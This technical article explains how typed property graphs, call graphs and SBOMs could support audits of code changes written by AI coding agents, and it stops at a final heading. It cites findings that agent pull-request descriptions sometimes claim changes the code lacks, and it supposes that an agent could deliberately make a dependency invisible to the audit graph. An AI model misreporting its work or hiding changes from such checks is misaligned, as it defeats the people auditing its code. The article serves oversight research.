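# Typed property graphs as a record of AI-written software: what dependency and provenance tracking predicts for auditing coding agents

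## What an audit of a code change asks, and what a typed property graph is

A typed property graph stores data as things and the links between them. Each thing and link has a declared type and can carry named values. Software engineers already use graphs to track what a program depends on, which components it contains and how it was built. In *Position*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (April 2026) propose making a typed property graph, instead of the code, the primary record of software that AI agents write. They call this design Agentic Consensus.

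A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository, edits files, runs commands and submits changes with limited supervision. In September 2026, more than 40% of the changes submitted on GitHub, the code-hosting site, began as an agent's draft. That was about 110 million changes, and the share was up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent-written changes get no review and that other agents often do the reviews that do happen, though people remain accountable for what goes in. Anyone who audits a change later has to work from whatever records exist.

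### Four questions about one change

Programmers keep code in a version control system, usually Git. A commit is a snapshot of all the project's files, with an author's name, a date, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. A diff is the list of lines that differ between two snapshots. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared copy of the project, with a description and a thread for discussion. A module is a unit of code, such as a file or a package, that other code can load by name. One module has a dependency on another when it needs the other to build or run. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from the bytes of a file. Any change to the bytes changes the fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Git names every commit by such a hash, so "the tests passed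 at commit 4e1d" refers to one exact state of the code.

Suppose a small web application has five modules. `app`, the program that users see, depends on `auth`, which handles logins, and on `util`, a set of helper functions. `auth` depends on `core`, and so does `report`, which produces monthly summaries. Somebody asks a coding agent to make the monthly report faster. The agent finds that `report` spends most of its time reading timestamps, so it rewrites the function in `core` that reads them and opens a pull request. The diff is twelve lines long, all in `core`. According to the description, the report now runs faster and all tests pass.

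Suppose that the new function ignores time zones. The monthly report comes out the same. But `auth` uses the same function to decide whether a login has expired, and not one line of `auth` appears in the diff. An auditor who wants to catch this, or to work out later how it got through, needs answers to four questions:

1. What does the change touch, and what depends on that?
2. Which inputs and which process produced it?
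3. Who asked for it and who authorised it, and what did they mean?
4. Which evidence supports it, and does that evidence still apply?

Most of what code reviewers have always wanted to know fits under one of these. Estes and colleagues started from seven information needs that an earlier study drew from 900 review threads, including the rationale for a change, its context and whether it was necessary. They added four that become pressing when agents write the changes: evidence of verification, the impact of the change, agreement between description and code, and provenance. Only provenance has no counterpart in pre-AI research on code review, perhaps because reviewers could ask the author.

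Practitioners report that they are stricter with AI-written changes on these points. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, using matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 61.1% said they required more evidence for the AI-written ones. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% when the code was AI-written, compared with 14.6% when it was human-written. The share who would block approval while some doubt remained was 43.9% for AI-written code and 19.4% for human-written code. These are questionnaire answers, and the same people may act differently in actual reviews.

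### What a diff, a commit history and a chat log leave open

Three records of the `core` change probably exist already: the diff, the project's commit history, and a log of the agent's session.

| Question | Diff | Commit history | Chat or session log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it touches, and what depends on that | The changed lines, without their dependents | Earlier changes to the same files | Files the agent opened and searches it ran |
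| Inputs and process | Nothing | The commit it started from | Model, prompt and commands, if anyone kept the log |
| Who asked and authorised, meaning what | Nothing | A name and a message, both supplied by the committer | The request in the requester's words, usually without an approval |
| Evidence, and whether it still applies | Changes to test files, without results | Nothing, unless somebody wrote it in a message | Test output from that session, with no sign of when it expires |

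The session log is the richest of the three, but Estes and colleagues found that it directly meets only one of their eleven needs, provenance, by recording the agent, the model and the task prompt. It gives no information on whether a change needs specialised expertise, and it only partly meets the other needs. To judge impact, for instance, a reviewer can see whether the agent searched for other uses of the function it edited and how many of the results it opened. This shows how thoroughly the agent looked, but if it never searched, `auth` won't appear in the log.

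The pull request's description can't reliably fill these gaps because it is a claim, meaning a statement that someone or something makes about the code. Evidence is an observed result that supports or contradicts a claim, such as a test run and its outcome. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests for agreement between description and code, and flagged 406 (1.7%) as clear mismatches. Rates by agent ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The scoring method caught only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, so the true share may well be higher. Among 432 full and partial mismatches sorted by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes that the code did not contain.

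However, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions generally match their edits. On one automatic measure of similarity in meaning, agents averaged 0.936 and human authors 0.929. The two findings are compatible. Most descriptions are accurate, but a reader can't identify the inaccurate ones from the description alone.

Wang and colleagues used their own judgement to rate several kinds of record, as they typically work by default, on six capabilities. They rated code with its diffs and tests as good at pointing to the exact artefact concerned, but only partly able to track whether evidence is still fresh or who had authority to decide. Chat logs scored lower, with no record of authority by default. Among existing practices, they rated a well-connected set of ordinary tools highest, with Git, automated tests and policy checks linked together. They concede that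 such a set of tools, or even a plain ledger of decisions, could have all six capabilities, and that a graph could lack them. They use a graph only because it lets a reviewer see dependencies and follow the paths between them.

### The property graph, formally

Angles, Bonifati and colleagues (2022), in *PG-Schema*, build a property graph *G* from five parts, written (*N*, *E*, *ρ*, *λ*, *π*):

- *N*, the nodes, of which there are finitely many;
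- *E*, the edges, also finite in number, none of which is itself a node;
- *ρ*, a function that gives every edge its source node and its target node, in that order;
- *λ*, a function that gives every node and every edge its labels, possibly none;
- *π*, a function that gives every node and every edge a record, meaning a finite list of keys with one value each.

Each of the five modules becomes a node with the label `Module`. The other two nodes in the example are *c1*, which has the label `Claim` and the text "auth rejects expired logins", and *t1*, which has the label `TestRun` and records one run of the login tests.

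```
 t1:TestRun --SUPPORTS--> c1:Claim
                              |
                            ABOUT
                              v
        app --DEPENDS_ON--> auth --DEPENDS_ON--> core <--DEPENDS_ON-- report
         |
         +----DEPENDS_ON--> util
```

So *N* has seven members and *E* has six. If *e1* is the leftmost edge in the bottom chain, then *ρ*(*e1*) = (`app`, `auth`) and *λ*(*e1*) = {`DEPENDS_ON`}. The record of the test run is *π*(*t1*) = {commit ↦ '4e1d', exitCode ↦ 0}. An exit code of 0 usually means that a program finished without error, and 4e1d is the commit before the agent's edit.

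The definition treats edges as objects in their own right, and *ρ* assigns each edge to a pair of nodes. Two modules can therefore have several edges between them, say one for a build-time dependency and one for a run-time dependency, and each edge can have its own properties, such as the tool that detected it.

### What a schema adds

Nothing so far stops anyone from drawing a `DEPENDS_ON` edge from a test run to a claim. A schema does. It declares which nodes and edges may exist, and a graph that meets the declaration conforms to it. In the notation of Angles and colleagues, a schema for the example could look like this:

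```
CREATE GRAPH TYPE auditGraph STRICT {
  (moduleType: Module {name STRING}),
  (claimType: Claim {text STRING}),
  (testRunType: TestRun {commit STRING, exitCode INT32}),
  (:moduleType)-[dependsType: DEPENDS_ON]->(:moduleType),
  (:claimType)-[aboutType: ABOUT]->(:moduleType),
  (:testRunType)-[supportsType: SUPPORTS]->(:claimType),
  FOR (m:moduleType) EXCLUSIVE m.name,
  FOR (c:claimType) MANDATORY (c)-[:aboutType]->()
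}
```

The first three lines inside the braces declare node types, each with a label and properties. The next three declare edge types, which also specify the node types at both ends. Types are closed by default, so a module with an undeclared property does not conform; the keyword `OPEN` allows such properties. `STRICT` requires every node and edge to fit a declared type, while `LOOSE` allows ones that don't, which suits a project that is only beginning to keep records.

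The last two lines are constraints. Angles and colleagues distinguish these from types by how much of the graph a checker has to inspect. Checking a type involves one element and at most its immediate neighbours, while checking a constraint may involve searching the whole graph. `EXCLUSIVE` here forbids two modules with the same name, and `MANDATORY` requires every claim to be about some module. Another keyword, `SINGLETON`, means "at most one". The example deliberately doesn't require every claim to have a supporting test run, because an auditor wants to see the unsupported claims, and a schema that forbade them would push people to leave them out.

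The case that matters for audit is checking a graph against a fixed set of types, which can be done efficiently. *Validation of graph databases against PG-Schema* (Ciszewski, Kłos and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check takes time polynomial in the size of the graph. The problem becomes NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known, only when the schema may grow as well and mixes "and" with "or" in deeply nested type definitions. These results don't cover constraints, because the time needed to check those depends on the query language they are written in.

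Node, edge and graph types are also part of GQL, the query language for property graphs that ISO/IEC (2024) published as an international standard on 12 April 2024. Angles and colleagues, some of whom sat on the standards committee, thought the first version had limited schema support and wrote PG-Schema to influence the next one. The standard is 610 pages of mostly informal prose. *MGQL* (Thimmaiah, Lin and Gligoric, 2026) has since given exact, computer-checked definitions for a large read-only part of GQL, including the rule for when a graph conforms to its schema.

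### One query: what does an edit to core affect?

The affected set of a change is the changed modules together with everything that depends on them, directly or indirectly. Some authors call it the blast radius. In GQL an auditor can ask for it in two lines:

```
MATCH TRAIL (m:Module)-[:DEPENDS_ON]->*(c:Module {name: 'core'})
RETURN m.name
```

Round brackets stand for nodes and the arrow for an edge. The star allows zero or more repetitions of the edge before it (*Graph Pattern Matching in GQL and SQL/PGQ*, 2021). The pattern therefore matches any module with a chain of `DEPENDS_ON` edges, of any length, leading to `core`. `TRAIL` forbids using the same edge twice in one chain, so the search ends even when modules depend on each other in a circle.

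The database finds every way of laying this pattern over the graph and puts each in a row of a table. `core` matches itself with zero edges. `auth` and `report` match with one edge each, and `app` matches with two, by way of `auth`. No chain leads from `util` to `core`, so `util` drops out. The affected set is `core`, `auth`, `app` and `report`. (If `app` also depended on `core` directly, it would appear in two rows, one per chain, and the auditor would write `RETURN DISTINCT` to merge them.)

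Following the arrows forwards from a module gives its dependency cone, which is the module and everything it depends on. The cone of `auth` is `auth` and `core`. The test run *t1* supports a claim about `auth`, but it ran at commit 4e1d, and the agent has since changed a module in that cone. The result is therefore stale, and somebody should rerun the login tests before anyone relies on it. An auditor who saw only the diff would have had no reason to think about logins.

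All this depends on whether the edges are correct, which depends on where they come from. In the example, a tool has read the code and drawn an edge wherever one module loads another. The graph is therefore a derived record, one that a tool can recompute from another record. The code is the primary record, the one treated as correct when the two disagree. If `auth` loads `core` and the graph has no edge between them, the graph is wrong. Wang and colleagues' original proposal would make the graph the primary record, so in the same case the code would be wrong.

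A schema does not detect a missing edge. If the edge from `auth` to `core` is deleted, the graph still conforms to the schema, but the query returns only `core` and `report`. It misses `auth`, where the fault causes the damage, and `app`, where users would encounter it.

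## Extracting a graph of program structure from code

Whether the graph has an edge from `auth` to `core` depends on the tool that read the code. Most of these tools use static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They are good at finding connections written explicitly in the code, but much worse at finding those determined only when the program runs.

### The code property graph

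A module graph has one node per module. Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*, described a much finer one, with nodes for single statements and expressions. Their code property graph combines three kinds of graph that compiler designers already used. This C function is enough to show all three:

```
void save(int trusted) {
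    int n = read_length();       // s1
    if (!trusted)                // p1
        if (n > MAX) return;     // p2, s2
    memcpy(buf, data, n);        // s3
}
```

`read_length` returns a number, `n`, that a user sent over the network. `memcpy` then copies `n` bytes into `buf`, which has room for `MAX` bytes. If `n` is larger than `MAX`, the copy overwrites whatever comes after `buf` in memory. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can often use to take over a program. The function checks `n`, but only when `trusted` is zero.

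The abstract syntax tree records how statements and expressions nest. For instance, it has a call to `memcpy` under *s3*, with `n` as the third argument. It doesn't record the order in which statements run or where the value of `n` came from.

The control-flow graph has a node for every statement and every predicate (a condition the program tests). Edges connect each node to those that can run next, so a predicate has two outgoing edges, labelled true and false.

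The program dependence graph has the same nodes as the control-flow graph but different edges. If one statement sets a variable and another uses that value, a data-dependence edge goes from the first to the second. A control-dependence edge goes from a predicate to a statement that runs only if the predicate has a certain outcome.

For `save`, leaving out the parameter and most of the syntax tree, the edges are:

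```
syntax tree     s1 -> '='          '=' -> n, call read_length
                s3 -> call memcpy  call memcpy -> buf, data, n

control flow    entry -> s1        s1 -> p1
                p1 -true-> p2      p1 -false-> s3
                p2 -true-> s2      p2 -false-> s3
                s2 -> exit         s3 -> exit

dependence      s1 -data:n-> p2         s1 -data:n-> s3
                p1 -control:true-> p2   p1 -control:false-> s3
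                p2 -control:true-> s2   p2 -control:false-> s3
```

Every statement and predicate has a node in all three graphs, and Yamaguchi and colleagues merge the graphs at those nodes. The merged graph has the nodes of the syntax tree and the edges of all three graphs. A query can therefore follow one kind of edge into *s3* and another kind out of it.

In a slightly simplified form of their notation, this query looks for unchecked input that reaches `memcpy`:

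```
MATCH[call to read_length] ∘ UNSANITIZED[comparison involving s] ∘ ARG3[memcpy]
```

Each part takes a set of nodes and returns another set, and the rightmost part runs first. `ARG3` returns the third argument of every call to `memcpy`, here the `n` in *s3*. `UNSANITIZED` follows data-dependence edges backwards from that statement to where the variable got its value, which is *s1*. It keeps *s1* only if some control-flow path leads from there to *s3* without reassigning `n` or passing a comparison that involves `n`. (The *s* in the query stands for the variable being followed.) The path from *s1* through *p1* to *s3* qualifies because it bypasses the check. `MATCH` then searches the syntax tree under *s1* for a call to `read_length`, finds one and returns it.

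Without the line `if (!trusted)`, every path to *s3* would go through the comparison and the query would return nothing. It would also return nothing if the comparison had the wrong limit, such as `n > 10 * MAX`, because the query counts any comparison as a check. Yamaguchi and colleagues accepted this in exchange for fewer false alarms.

"Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs" describes a graph of the Linux kernel with 52 million nodes and 87 million edges. Four queries on it led to 18 previously unreported vulnerabilities. The query for buffer overflows returned eleven functions, seven of which were vulnerable. The paper also sorts the 88 kernel vulnerabilities reported in 2012 into twelve types and concludes that graph queries could describe ten. The other two are race conditions, which depend on timing at run time, and design errors, which nobody can recognise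 without knowing the intended design. The need to know the intended design also limits any attempt to recover a project's commitments from its code.

### Combining the graph with language models

The original software, Joern, is still under development, and ShiftLeft's *Code Property Graph* now specifies a small language-independent schema that other tools can extend. Much recent work tries to connect such graphs to language models. *LLMxCPG* (2025) uses the graph to cut a program down to the lines relevant to a possible vulnerability, then trains a model on those extracts. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) lets the model itself retrieve information from the graph. Models often wrote invalid graph queries, apparently because their training data contained few examples of the query language, so this system provides ready-made tools for common analyses.

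In *Hound* (Mueller, 2025), the language model also draws the graph, including edges such as "guarded by" that a parser would not produce. On five projects, this raised the share of vulnerabilities found to 31.2%, from 8.3% for a model without the graph. The combined score for accuracy and completeness (F1) rose only from 9.8% to 14.2%. These figures imply that about one finding in eleven was correct, compared with one in eight for the baseline. The tests used 2025 models, and current ones may do much better.

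Coding agents can also use such graphs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool with two such commands. One returns everything that depends on a given function, which is essentially the affected-set query, and the other lists the test files that cover a given source file.

### Where edges go missing

Both that command and the affected-set query need links between functions or modules. A call graph has a node for every function and an edge from each caller to each function it may call. A static tool has to work out those edges from the program's text, which it can't do in several common situations.

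Suppose that `auth` loads `core` with this line, and that a settings file contains the word "core":

```
clock = import_module(settings["clock"])
```

In a dynamic import, the program computes the module's name as it runs. A tool that reads only the code gets a variable instead of a name, so it adds no edge to the graph for that import.

Reflection causes the same trouble within a single language. A Java program can create an object from a class whose name it holds in a string. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) traces one such case into the source code of OPAL, a static-analysis tool. OPAL resolves the name if it is a constant and otherwise gives up without a warning. One reflective call can leave a whole library out of the graph. *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) tried eight static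 analyses on the XML library Xerces, which the test program started through reflection. Four of them produced a graph with none of the library's own functions in it.

Frameworks often call an application's code without a matching call in the application itself. In an Android example from Samhi (2024), an app calls `execute` on a background task, and the system later runs the task's `doInBackground` function. Annotations and decorators, which tag a function so that a framework can find it, work similarly. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) describes a Python package whose tagged functions run when something reads an attribute that has no value yet.

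Generated code may not be in the repository. A build step can write source files from an interface description, and a tool that runs before that step finds only the description. When one service calls another, their code may be in different repositories and languages. If `report` fetched its data from another server, the code would contain a call to a networking library and an address in a string.

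However, these famous cases may not be the main ones. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) traced most missed functions in Java programs to objects that pass through non-Java code and calls that the Java runtime makes itself. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski found that many missing edges in the Python program asciinema came from everyday constructs, such as methods called on a stored object and functions that run when a `with` block opens or closes a resource.

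Code graphs for agents also miss some fine-grained dependencies. *EA-Graph* (2026) points out that they record named items such as functions and tables, but not the single table entry that some behaviour relies on.

### Precision and recall

Let *S* be the set of edges in a static call graph, and *G* the set of calls that some run of the program could make. Then

- precision = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*|, the share of the graph's edges that are real;
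- recall = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|, the share of real edges that the graph contains.

Nobody can compute *G* in general, because a program may have infinitely many possible runs. Researchers therefore run the program on many inputs and record a set *D* of calls that actually happened. Precision measured against *D* can only be too low, because some edges that look false belong to runs nobody tried. Recall can be wrong in either direction. Helm and colleagues prove that if the measured recall is *r*, and *D* contains a share *c* of the real edges, then

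*r* · *c* ≤ true recall ≤ 1 − (1 − *r*) · *c*.

For example, if the measured recall is 58.2% and the recordings cover 80% of the real edges, the true recall lies between 46.6% and 66.6%.

Researchers measured several analyses on Batik, a Java graphics program. The simplest, class-hierarchy analysis, draws an edge from a call to every version of the function that the declared types allow. A stricter one, 0-CFA, tracks which objects can reach each call. For Python, *DyPyBench* (2024) compared graphs from the tool PyCG with recorded calls, and *NoCFG* (2021) made the same comparison for its own tool. *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (2026) tested five tools on small Android apps from a benchmark.

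| Programs | Analysis | Recall of edges | Precision of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batik, Java (Helm and colleagues) | OPAL, class hierarchy | 93.1% | 0.9% |
| Batik, Java (Helm and colleagues) | OPAL, 0-CFA | 58.2% | 21.6% |
| Batik, Java (Helm and colleagues) | Doop, 0-CFA | 30.0% | 21.6% |
| 39 Python projects (*DyPyBench*) | PyCG | 49% | |
| Python projects (*NoCFG*) | NoCFG | 89.0% | 89.7% |
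| Small Android apps (*Where Call Graphs Fall Short*) | FlowDroid, MaMaDroid | 15.2% | |
| Small Android apps (*Where Call Graphs Fall Short*) | Androguard | 100% | |

The rows come from different programs and different ways of choosing runs, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking languages or tools. PyCG's 49% probably overstates the problem for an auditor, since most of the missed calls were to Python's built-in types, not to the project's own code.

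The two OPAL rows show the choice an auditor faces. The class-hierarchy graph contains most of the real edges, but it has five million edges in all, so an affected set drawn from it would probably include much of the program. The 0-CFA graph has about 129,000 edges but lacks two in five of the recorded calls. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) also found that the more precise methods missed more code. The static tools in that study failed to find 61% of the functions that ran.

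Results on small test programs are weak evidence of how well a tool works on real ones. PyCG passes 103 of 112 small tests, but *PyCG* (2021) reports recall of about 70% on five real applications, measured against call graphs drawn by hand for the paper. Rafieian and colleagues examined edges that Java tools had missed in real programs and found that only 2.9% matched a pattern from their collection of small tests.

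### What one missing edge costs

The five-module example has four `DEPENDS_ON` edges. If a tool misses one of them, recall is 75% whichever one it is, but the effect on the affected set of `core` varies a lot:

| Missing edge | Affected set that the query returns |
|---|---|
| None | `core`, `auth`, `app`, `report` |
| `app` to `util` | `core`, `auth`, `app`, `report` |
| `app` to `auth` | `core`, `auth`, `report` |
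| `report` to `core` | `core`, `auth`, `app` |
| `auth` to `core` | `core`, `report` |

The dynamic import in `auth` removes the last of these edges and so shrinks the dependency cone of `auth` to `auth` alone. The old login tests would then look up to date, and any scheme that detects stale results by fingerprinting the cone would also wrongly treat them as current.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski measured this effect in two Python programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, no path in Joern's graph led from the program's starting points to 123 of its 134 functions. When they ran the program, 113 of the 123 executed. Adding four missing edges to the graph made 50 of those reachable. Three of the four were missing because asciinema stores a class for each command and later creates an object from whichever one the user picked. In Sublist3r, the graph showed 24 functions as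 unreachable, but 19 of them ran, and a single missing edge accounted for 11. The researchers chose these programs because Joern's graph disagreed with one drawn by hand, so the two programs are not typical. In these programs, five security warnings concerned functions that the graph showed as unreachable, and all five functions ran.

Established practice therefore supports the prediction that auditors of coding agents can use an extracted graph to confirm that a dependency exists, because each edge leads to a particular place in the code that they can check. They cannot conclude from a missing edge that there is no dependency, and they have no particular place to check for one.

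### Code that agents write

The recall figures above come from software that people wrote, much of it before coding agents existed. It is not yet clear whether extracting a graph from agents' code is easier or harder. The evidence on agents is indirect, but it fits both halves of the prediction.

*How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) gave agents a call graph to help them locate faults. One Linux bug showed up in the network file system, but the fault was in a different layer, the code for remote procedure calls. Call edges led to the faulty file, which an agent without the graph had not found after 42 actions. In another bug, a WiFi card hung when the computer went to sleep. The agent followed call edges into the power-management code and never reached the card's driver, because the driver loads its firmware by a route that has no direct call edge. An auditor following the same graph would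 also have missed the driver.

Agents also overlook dependents when they make changes. In *Update from Hell* (2026), agents upgraded the libraries a project relies on. Some found the relevant change in the library but missed wrappers, helper functions or call sites that it affected. An auditor most needs a complete affected set in these cases.

An agent can also change how much a tool can extract. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent reports on 47 missed edges and told it to rewrite the code so that the tools could follow it. It succeeded in 30 cases, and the rewritten programs passed tests that a second agent had written. In one program, a single edit restored 31 edges. A project could reasonably make this a standing instruction to its agents. But an agent could also, by accident or on purpose, replace an ordinary call with a reflective one, which could remove a dependency from the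 graph without changing how the program behaves.

### What traces and build data recover

Runtime tracing can supplement static analysis. If `auth` loads `core` when the program runs, a trace of one login would contain the call and supply the edge that static analysis missed.

Traces help, by an amount that depends on the program. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite two studies of Eclipse Steady, a tool that combines static analysis with recorded test runs. Of the cases where an application could reach vulnerable library code, 7.9% in the first study and 11.7% in the second were found only by combining the two methods. In *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, better static models of dynamic features raised the median share of executed Java functions in the graph from 88.4% to 93.5%. This closed a little under half of the gap to full coverage but made the analysis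 much slower.

But a trace covers only the code that ran. Samhi reports that automated runs of 1,000 Android apps reached 8% of the code on average. For a new pull request, the only traces may come from the tests, which the agent may also have written.

Build tools track which source files a build step generated and which libraries it linked in, so they can supply the generated code that a scan of the repository misses. They would not help with the dynamic import in `auth`, because the program reads the module's name from the settings file only after the build. None of the studies above measured how many edges build data restores.

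A more modest remedy is to mark where the graph may be incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that changes "unreachable" to "unknown" when a function's name or surroundings look suspicious. It corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema but none of the five that involved security warnings, because the missing edges were several calls away from the functions concerned. Rafieian and colleagues instead added warnings about missing edges to the analysis tools, at the points where those tools stop the analysis. They estimate that these warnings flag between 74% and 92% of missed edges in programs not used to develop them, without running the programs. In the example, such a warning would point to the import line in `auth`, and the auditor could look up the name in the settings file. Rafieian and colleagues did not measure how many of the warnings are false alarms, because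 an edge may be real even if no recorded run used it.

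## Software bills of materials as graphs of declared components

The graphs in the previous section cover code inside one program. Most programs also load libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries load others. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these components and the relations between them.

SBOMs usually list packages, which are units of software that somebody publishes under a name and version number. The five-module web application would probably be a single component in its own SBOM, so the edge from `auth` to `core` would not appear. An SBOM helps an auditor see which external packages a change brought in.

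### What an SBOM holds

The most widely endorsed baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and 17 other US and foreign agencies co-wrote the document. It lists 17 data fields, up from seven in 2021. Eight describe a component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, with what tool, and whether before, during or after the build.

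An SBOM should list every component, including dependencies of dependencies. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't in the SBOM. A code graph extracted by static analysis can't support this kind of inference from a missing entry. For an SBOM, the inference is safe only if the list is complete, and checking completeness is outside the guidance's scope.

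### Typed elements and relationships

Two formats are in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX, and both are close to the typed property graph defined earlier.

In SPDX 3, packages, files, vulnerabilities and people are all elements. A relationship is a typed link from one element to one or more others, and *RelationshipType* defines nearly 60 types. `contains` means that one element includes another, `dependsOn` means that it needs the other, and `hasProvidedDependency` means that the other should already be installed when it is needed. Some relationships can also specify when they apply, such as at build time or run time. Some types restrict which elements they can connect. For example, `affects` has to start from a vulnerability. An SPDX file can be loaded into a graph database by turning each element into a node and each relationship into an edge, or into several edges if it has several targets.

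CycloneDX lists the components in one block and the dependencies in another. Ecma International, a standards body, published version 1.7 in December 2025 as Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). Suppose that the web application is a product called `portal`, and that it uses a made-up library, `pagekit`, to draw its pages. `pagekit` needs `templater`, which needs `yamlread` to read settings files. Part of the SBOM for `portal` would look like this:

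```
"components": [
  {"type": "library", "bom-ref": "yamlread-1.4", "name": "yamlread",
   "version": "1.4", "purl": "pkg:pypi/yamlread@1.4"},
  ...
],
"dependencies": [
  {"ref": "portal-2.1",    "dependsOn": ["pagekit-5.2"]},
  {"ref": "pagekit-5.2",   "dependsOn": ["templater-3.1"]},
  {"ref": "templater-3.1", "dependsOn": ["yamlread-1.4"]}
],
"compositions": [
  {"aggregate": "complete", "dependencies": ["portal-2.1"]}
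]
```

Other parts of the file refer to the component by its `bom-ref` label. The `purl`, or package URL, identifies the package outside the file by its registry, name and version. (PyPI is the main public registry for Python packages.) The last block states whether the dependency list is complete; other possible values include `incomplete` and `unknown`. An auditor should read "complete" as a claim by whoever made the SBOM, since nothing in the format tests it.

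### A flaw three steps down

The company that makes `portal` also sells two other products, `kiosk` and `billing`. It loads all three SBOMs into one graph, in which every arrow is a `DEPENDS_ON` edge:

```
portal 2.1 ---> pagekit 5.2 ---> templater 3.1 ---> yamlread 1.4
                                      ^
kiosk 1.0 ----------------------------+

billing 3.0 ---> yamlread 1.6
```

One morning the maintainers of `yamlread` announce that every version before 1.5 has a flaw: a specially written settings file can make it run commands. The company first looks for nodes that match the announcement. Version 1.4 does and version 1.6 does not, which is why each version needs its own node. It then asks which products lead to the vulnerable one:

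```
MATCH TRAIL (p:Product)-[:DEPENDS_ON]->*(c:Component {purl: 'pkg:pypi/yamlread@1.4'})
RETURN DISTINCT p.name
```

`templater` is one step away from the flaw, `pagekit` and `kiosk` are two steps away, and `portal` is three. Only `kiosk` and `portal` have the label `Product`, so the query returns those two. This is the affected-set query applied to packages instead of modules. The developers of `portal` chose `pagekit` and may never have heard of `yamlread`, so they could easily have read the announcement and ignored it.

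The answer means that `portal` contains the flawed code, but an attacker may not be able to reach it, because `portal` may never pass an outsider's file to `yamlread`. Both formats let a producer state in machine-readable form that a flaw doesn't affect its software, for instance with the SPDX relationship `doesNotAffect`. To justify that statement, the producer needs to know which functions can run. This again requires a call graph, and call graphs have missing edges.

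The query also fails if one link in the chain is absent, or if two SBOMs identify the same component differently. Both happen often.

### How generators build the list

People rarely write SBOMs by hand. A generator can work from a manifest, the file in which developers declare the packages they want, often with a range of acceptable versions. The manifest for `portal` would list `pagekit` but not the libraries that `pagekit` brings in. A generator can also work from a lockfile, which the package manager writes once it has chosen an exact version of every package. The lockfile for `portal` would list all three libraries. Or a generator can scan the finished product, such as a container image (a bundle of a program with everything it needs to run), for traces of installed packages.

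*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that 74.4% of the dependencies found in its test projects had no explicit version. A query for versions of `yamlread` before 1.5 can't reliably match an entry that has no version. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) recommends lockfiles for this reason.

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much three popular generators leave out. They took 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, created a fresh lockfile for each, and counted the share of packages in the lockfiles that appeared in the SBOM:

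| Generator | JavaScript, with lockfiles | Rust, with lockfiles | Without lockfiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Nearly complete for JavaScript, 3.2% for Rust |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | Empty SBOM |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | Empty SBOM |

The two low JavaScript figures look worse than they are because Prado and colleagues counted development dependencies, many of which Syft and Trivy leave out. These are packages that developers use for testing and building but don't ship. In one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that ship and none of the 4,930 that don't. Someone who wants to know what customers are running might prefer that list. But Syft includes development dependencies when a project uses a different package manager.

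For auditing an agent, an SBOM that includes development tools is better than one that covers only what ships. If an agent adds a testing tool, the second kind of SBOM will omit it, even though the tool will run on developers' machines and the company's build servers, and attackers have targeted such tools before.

Other gaps were mistakes. cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder named `examples`. It also uses names and version numbers in file names to guess which libraries somebody copied into the project by hand, and this once produced a component called `for@license`. Trivy sometimes dropped a development package but kept one of that package's dependencies and attached it directly to the product.

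The generators also identified the same package in different ways. One project used a package from a specific GitHub commit. Trivy recorded its version as 0.1.3, cdxgen recorded the commit hash and Syft recorded a web address. A query for version 0.1.3 would find the package in only one of the three SBOMs. None of the generators filled in the supplier, one of the original seven fields, and all the tools in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* scored below 20% accuracy on that field.

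Even 100% in the table means complete only relative to a lockfile. Prado and colleagues deliberately left out anything that a program fetches or loads only when it runs, and a lockfile can't list packages that somebody installed without the package manager. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 container images in which 51% contained manually installed packages, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations. The paper also cites a comparison in which nine scanners, run on the same application, reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies.

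### What the law requires

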